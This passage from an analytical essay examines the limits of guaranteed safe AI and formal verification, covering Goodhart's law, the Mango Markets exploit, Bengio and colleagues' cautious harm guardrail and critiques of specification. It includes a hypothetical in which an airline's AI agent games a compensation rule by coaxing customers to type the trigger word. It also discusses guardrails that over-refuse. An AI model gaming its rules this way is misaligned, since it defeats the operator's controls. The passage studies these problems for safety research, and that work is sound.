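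| A request to a model is harmful | The AI company | Its policy, labelled examples and blocking threshold | That the model never answers a request labelled prohibited | The company reclassifies requests as rival models improve |
| An agent's action is within its permission | The company that runs it, or the user | Rules in code, a database or a prompt | That no cancellation goes through unless the customer owns the ticket | Anthropic decided that its models had gone too far |

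None of these reversals exposed a mistake in a proof, partly because most of the cases had no proof. Two began with programming errors, in CICFlowMeter and The DAO, and formal verification could have caught both if somebody had first stated what the programs should do. Most of the others happened because a new fact emerged, somebody changed their mind, or somebody with more authority overruled whoever made the record.

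The cases differ most in how much authority the record has. An access policy nearly settles what is permitted, because a file's owner may usually give access to anyone she chooses. Malwarebytes' list settles only what its scanner blocks, and Enigma could ask a court to overrule it. Amazon's refusals to Perplexity were clear and dated, but the appeals court decided the case without saying whether they counted. A proof about a record is most useful when the person who keeps the record also has final authority over the question.

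### Most cases meet more than one obstacle

Uncomputability is the only obstacle to recognizing Cohen's viruses. Every other case involves both missing facts and disputed standards.

| Case | A fact that the record lacked | A standard that people could dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic labels | Whether a flow carried a password guess | Whether a failed connection counts as an attack |
| Alerts | Who was running the scanner | How much risk to accept from old machines |
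| Antivirus labels | What the program's author intended | Whether paying for software with adware is wrong |
| Access policies | Whether the contractor still had a job | Whether staff on leave should keep their access |
| Hacking law | Who had used a former employee's login | Whether a customer's permission is enough |
| Smart contracts | Whether Eisenberg had promised to repay | Whether the code overrides the ordinary idea of theft |
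| Acceptable-use rules | Whether the sender runs the server | Whether a model should help anybody break into a payment system |
| AI agents | Whether the user or a stranger's email prompted the action | What counts as explicitly asking for compensation |

Access policies are the only case with all three obstacles, because they also run into uncomputability in the safety question that Harrison and colleagues studied. Solving one obstacle does not remove the others. For example, an AI company that confirms that the sender runs the server must still decide whether to help her attack it.

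### Replacing the word with something measurable

The most common way to build a word like "malicious" into a guarantee is to replace it with a condition that a program can check. Analysts can treat rare activity as malicious, for example, and researchers count how many antivirus engines flag a file. These proxies are easy to compute and often agree with people's judgments, but they can also block a legitimate administrator or let a thief through.

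Dalrymple and colleagues also discuss "conservative" conditions, which are sufficient for safety but not necessary. They may block harmless things but should never let a harmful one through. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the paper, gives an example from biology in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argues that guaranteeing a new virus cannot infect people does not require simulating a human body. It is enough to compare each of the virus's proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells, and to reject the virus if any pair might let it in. She accepts that this test would also reject some helpful gene therapies.

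Unnecessary refusals are often worth accepting, but nobody can show that a condition is sufficient without saying what it is sufficient for. A rule that confines the node-ipc package to its own folder is sufficient to guarantee an exact property, that the package does not overwrite users' files. The rule is not sufficient to stop the package being malicious, because the package could still use the computer to mine Bitcoin. A stricter condition therefore rules out the harms that somebody has listed, but not necessarily others.

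### Goodhart's law and the price of MNGO

Proxies are also less reliable when somebody has a reason to work against them. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a proxy can match people's judgments of harm in normal situations but stop matching them once something optimizes for the proxy. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. People often state it as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

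Before lending, the Mango Markets program, for example, had to estimate roughly what someone would pay for a borrower's collateral if the borrower defaulted. It used the price reported by outside exchanges. That is a sensible proxy for ordinary borrowers, since someone with $1,000 in a coin can hardly move its price. Eisenberg had both a reason to push the price up and the money to do it. The reported price was still accurate in that people were trading at it, but it no longer measured what the collateral would sell for.

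Dalrymple and colleagues try to limit this problem by requiring a specification to be something a system can satisfy completely, unlike a score that can always go higher. A system that only has to keep its loans under a limit gains nothing by reducing them further. This helps when the system's aim is to satisfy the specification, but not with someone like Eisenberg, who wanted the money and saw the lending rule only as an obstacle.

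AI agents could end up in his position. Suppose an airline adopted Hong and colleagues' suggested rule, which unblocks the compensation tool when a customer replies "compensation". If the airline trained its agent to close complaints quickly, the agent might learn to tell every annoyed customer to type that word. Every payment would then satisfy the rule, even though the agent had offered each one unprompted, which the airline wanted to prevent.

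### Proving things about a recorded decision

Engineers can also leave the judgment to a person and prove that the system follows it, as Zelkova's proofs about access policies do. Steve Omohundro, another author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, proposes the same for machines that make DNA. In a comment on Ammann's reply, he says he doesn't expect a program to work out which sequences are safe for humans. Instead, a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and a "gatekeeper" between the AI system and the machine would check each order against the list. Engineers would then only have to ensure that nothing bypasses the gatekeeper. Dalrymple and colleagues had described a more ambitious AI system that verifies for each sequence that the risk of harmful use stays below a set bound. The list is far easier to build because biologists judge which sequences are safe.

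This approach also leaves the decision with people who can be held accountable for it. If a dangerous sequence gets onto the list, the board can find out who approved it and why.

The weak point is the access policy itself. Suppose it has 1,000 entries, each with an independent 1 percent chance of being out of date. The chance that all 1,000 are current is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004 percent. A proof that the system follows the policy would then almost certainly cover at least one permission that nobody would approve today.

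A proof about a record can show that a decision is recent, but not that it is still right. A system could refuse every request that relies on an approval more than 90 days old, and engineers could prove that it always does. The contractor's access, which the administrator approved in the spring, would have lapsed before the September exam. The exclusions in detection rules, most of which are still in force after three years, would have come up for review several times. The drawback is a steady flow of renewal requests, which people may approve as readily as Yan's participants approved their assistant's requests.

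### Learning the word from examples

A company can instead train a program to recognize harm and attach a probability to each answer. Bengio and colleagues show how to make that probability cautious. They consider a set of theories about the world that all fit the data, one of which is right, though nobody knows which. If an action's risk is acceptable even under the most pessimistic theory, it must be acceptable under the right one. Some theories fit the data much better than others, so the method leaves out the least plausible.

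Each theory's weight is its probability given the data so far. The method keeps a theory if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that theory and all more likely theories. Suppose an AI company considers three theories about who asks its model to test a shop's server for the Log4j flaw.

| Theory | Weight | Combined weight with likelier theories | Probability that helping leads to harm |
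|---|---|---|---|
| A: almost all senders are administrators | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1% |
| B: a few are intruders | 0.3 | 0.9 | 5% |
| C: almost all are intruders | 0.1 | 1.0 | 90% |

With α at 0.2, the company keeps A and B but drops C, because 0.1 is less than 0.2 × 1.0. The highest remaining estimate, 5 percent, becomes the upper limit on the risk. With α at 0.05, the company also keeps C, and the limit rises to 90 percent.

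Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, this limit never falls below the risk according to the true theory, provided α is smaller than δ times the weight the true theory had before any data arrived. If the company wants 95 percent confidence (δ = 0.05) and gave the true theory a starting weight of 1 percent, α has to be below 0.0005. Theories with very little weight then count, so the company would probably turn away many honest administrators.

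Their experiment had the same trade-off. An agent played a simulated slot machine with ten arms that exploded if a payout exceeded a fixed threshold. When α was close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action. When α was close to 1, it rejected few, and the agent often set off an explosion. At intermediate values, it performed much like a simpler guardrail that averages the theories' estimates. Harm was defined as a payout above the threshold, so the experiment tested the probabilities but not anyone's understanding of harm.

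The method suits uncertainty about a fact, such as who is sending a request, because there is a right answer and evidence bears on it. It works less well when the uncertainty is about what a word means. Suppose one theory defines "harmful" as whatever hurts people, and another defines it as whatever the company's reviewers mark as harmful. As long as the reviewers are right, both theories predict the same labels, so data cannot separate them. Bengio and colleagues raise this problem for any mechanism that records harm and might fail. If the mechanism fails, the data start to favour the wrong theory. A system that keeps both theories in the set might avoid tampering with the record, provided the correct theory counts tampering as harm. Keeping both would not correct the errors of reviewers who had faithfully followed a bad guideline from the start.

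A disputed standard causes more trouble, because the proof assumes that one of the theories is true. In the keystroke recorder case, the employer and the staff agree on all the facts, but the probability of harm is near 0 under the employer's standard and near 1 under the staff's. Taking the higher number blocks the recorder, so any standard that stays in the set can block an action on its own. Whether the staff's standard stays in depends on α and on whose labels the company used, so these choices, which look technical, determine whose view counts.

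### Proving only what needs no judgment

Engineers can avoid the disputed words. A program is memory-safe if it never reads or writes outside the memory it is allowed to use. Morris's worm attacked the finger service with an oversized request that overwrote other data. A memory-safe version of the service would have stopped that attack without anyone having to decide whether Morris was authorized. Whether a program is memory-safe doesn't depend on a court ruling or on anyone's contract.

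However, such properties allow many attacks. The worm also guessed passwords, and a memory-safe server still accepts a correct guess. Most of the true attacks at the Illinois supercomputing centre began with the misuse of an existing account, which memory safety does not prevent either.

Even a proof of an exact property depends on a model of the machine. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have hacked formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. Ammann quotes the critic Andrew Dickson making a similar point about the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. The proof covered bugs in the onboard software, but not a short circuit or the landing itself.

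### Whether specification is the hard part

Dalrymple and colleagues write that provably compliant cybersecurity, remote kill switches and similar measures may be feasible even if their most ambitious proposals are not. They call "quick partial successes" plausible but give no date. In one of their examples, an AI system replaces old software with a version that it has proved free of bugs. It infers from the old code what the software was meant to do, and works out the specification with the software's stakeholders.

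The second part of that plan is important because an AI system that had only The DAO's code to go on might have concluded that repeated withdrawals were part of the design, as the anonymous letter claimed. Almost any token holder could have corrected it, but the engineers would have had to ask and decide whose answer to accept.

Dickson expects AI to help with proving theorems, but his main objection is that "many of the greatest challenges arise earlier in the process, around modelling and specification". Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used tool for testing software, makes a related argument in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He distinguishes the properties people want, the specification, the implementation and reality, and finds a substantial gap between each and the next. For the company's login server, the property is that only authorized people get in, the specification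 is that no session opens without the right password, the implementation is the server's code, and the reality includes a colleague sitting down at a sick employee's desk. A proof closes only the gap between the specification and the code. Hatfield-Dodds says of the guaranteed safe AI design that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit".

Some of the criticism overstates what the programme promises. Dickson complains that its supporters expect failure rates of zero, and Martinez Suñe replies that a specification can allow for some probability of a harmful outcome. That answers the complaint, but the probability is still meaningless until someone specifies which outcomes are harmful.

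One of Ammann's answers about specification is that engineers don't always need to define safety in full. In a design called black-box simplex, a capable AI controller runs the system, and a simpler backup controller stands ready. Engineers prove only that the backup can return the system to safety from wherever the AI controller takes it over the next couple of steps. This could work for an electricity grid, or for a server that its owner can restore from a copy. It would not help the university once a student had read the exam answers, because a backup controller can't undo that.

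She also expects AI to improve specifications by finding surprising consequences and counterexamples for people to judge instead of formulas. This is her strongest answer. Zelkova already does something similar when it finds requests that only one of two policies allows. The method works when people know what they want but have written it down badly. It would not settle the dispute over the keystroke recorder.

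Ammann doesn't think her approach is promising for chatbots, because ordinary language is too open for anybody to specify safety formally. She says it suits areas that scientists already understand well. One critic in the discussion below her post complains that supporters talk about closed, well-understood areas when they argue that the approach is feasible, but about powerful AI when they argue that it is needed. The complaint is fair for agents that take instructions in ordinary language. It is less fair for the software that such agents might attack, because a server without exploitable flaws is harder to break into, whatever the agent intends. Hatfield-Dodds also broadly favours using AI to write verified software, though not as a substitute for work on AI safety.

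Later evidence mostly supports the critics' view of where the difficulty lies. The 2025 benchmark that ARIA cites gave language models finished specifications and measured how often the models could write programs that met them. The high score in one language is an encouraging sign for proving, which Dickson had already expected to improve.

Hong and colleagues came closer to testing whether AI can write the requirements. For the medical records assistant, a model wrote 50 rules. The hazard analysis, which lists ways a system could cause harm and derives a rule against each, produced 5,138 candidates. A person would need more than two working weeks to read them at one minute each. The researchers sampled 205, had a model merge these, sampled again, and ended up with 88 requirements from both sources. They set aside 31 of the 88, including some that a model had invented and the available tools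 could not carry out, and no medical expert had judged the other 57.

AI can draft far more rules than people can easily check, and it can't settle which rules a company should want. Two of the benchmarks that Hong and colleagues reviewed, MobileSafetyBench and MPCI, test whether agents protect privacy. MobileSafetyBench requires an agent always to ask before sharing private information, while MPCI requires it to share confidential information in "suitable" social settings and refuse in others. An engineer could easily write a guardrail for the first requirement and prove that it works, but an agent that obeyed it would keep interrupting users in situations where MPCI requires it to go ahead.
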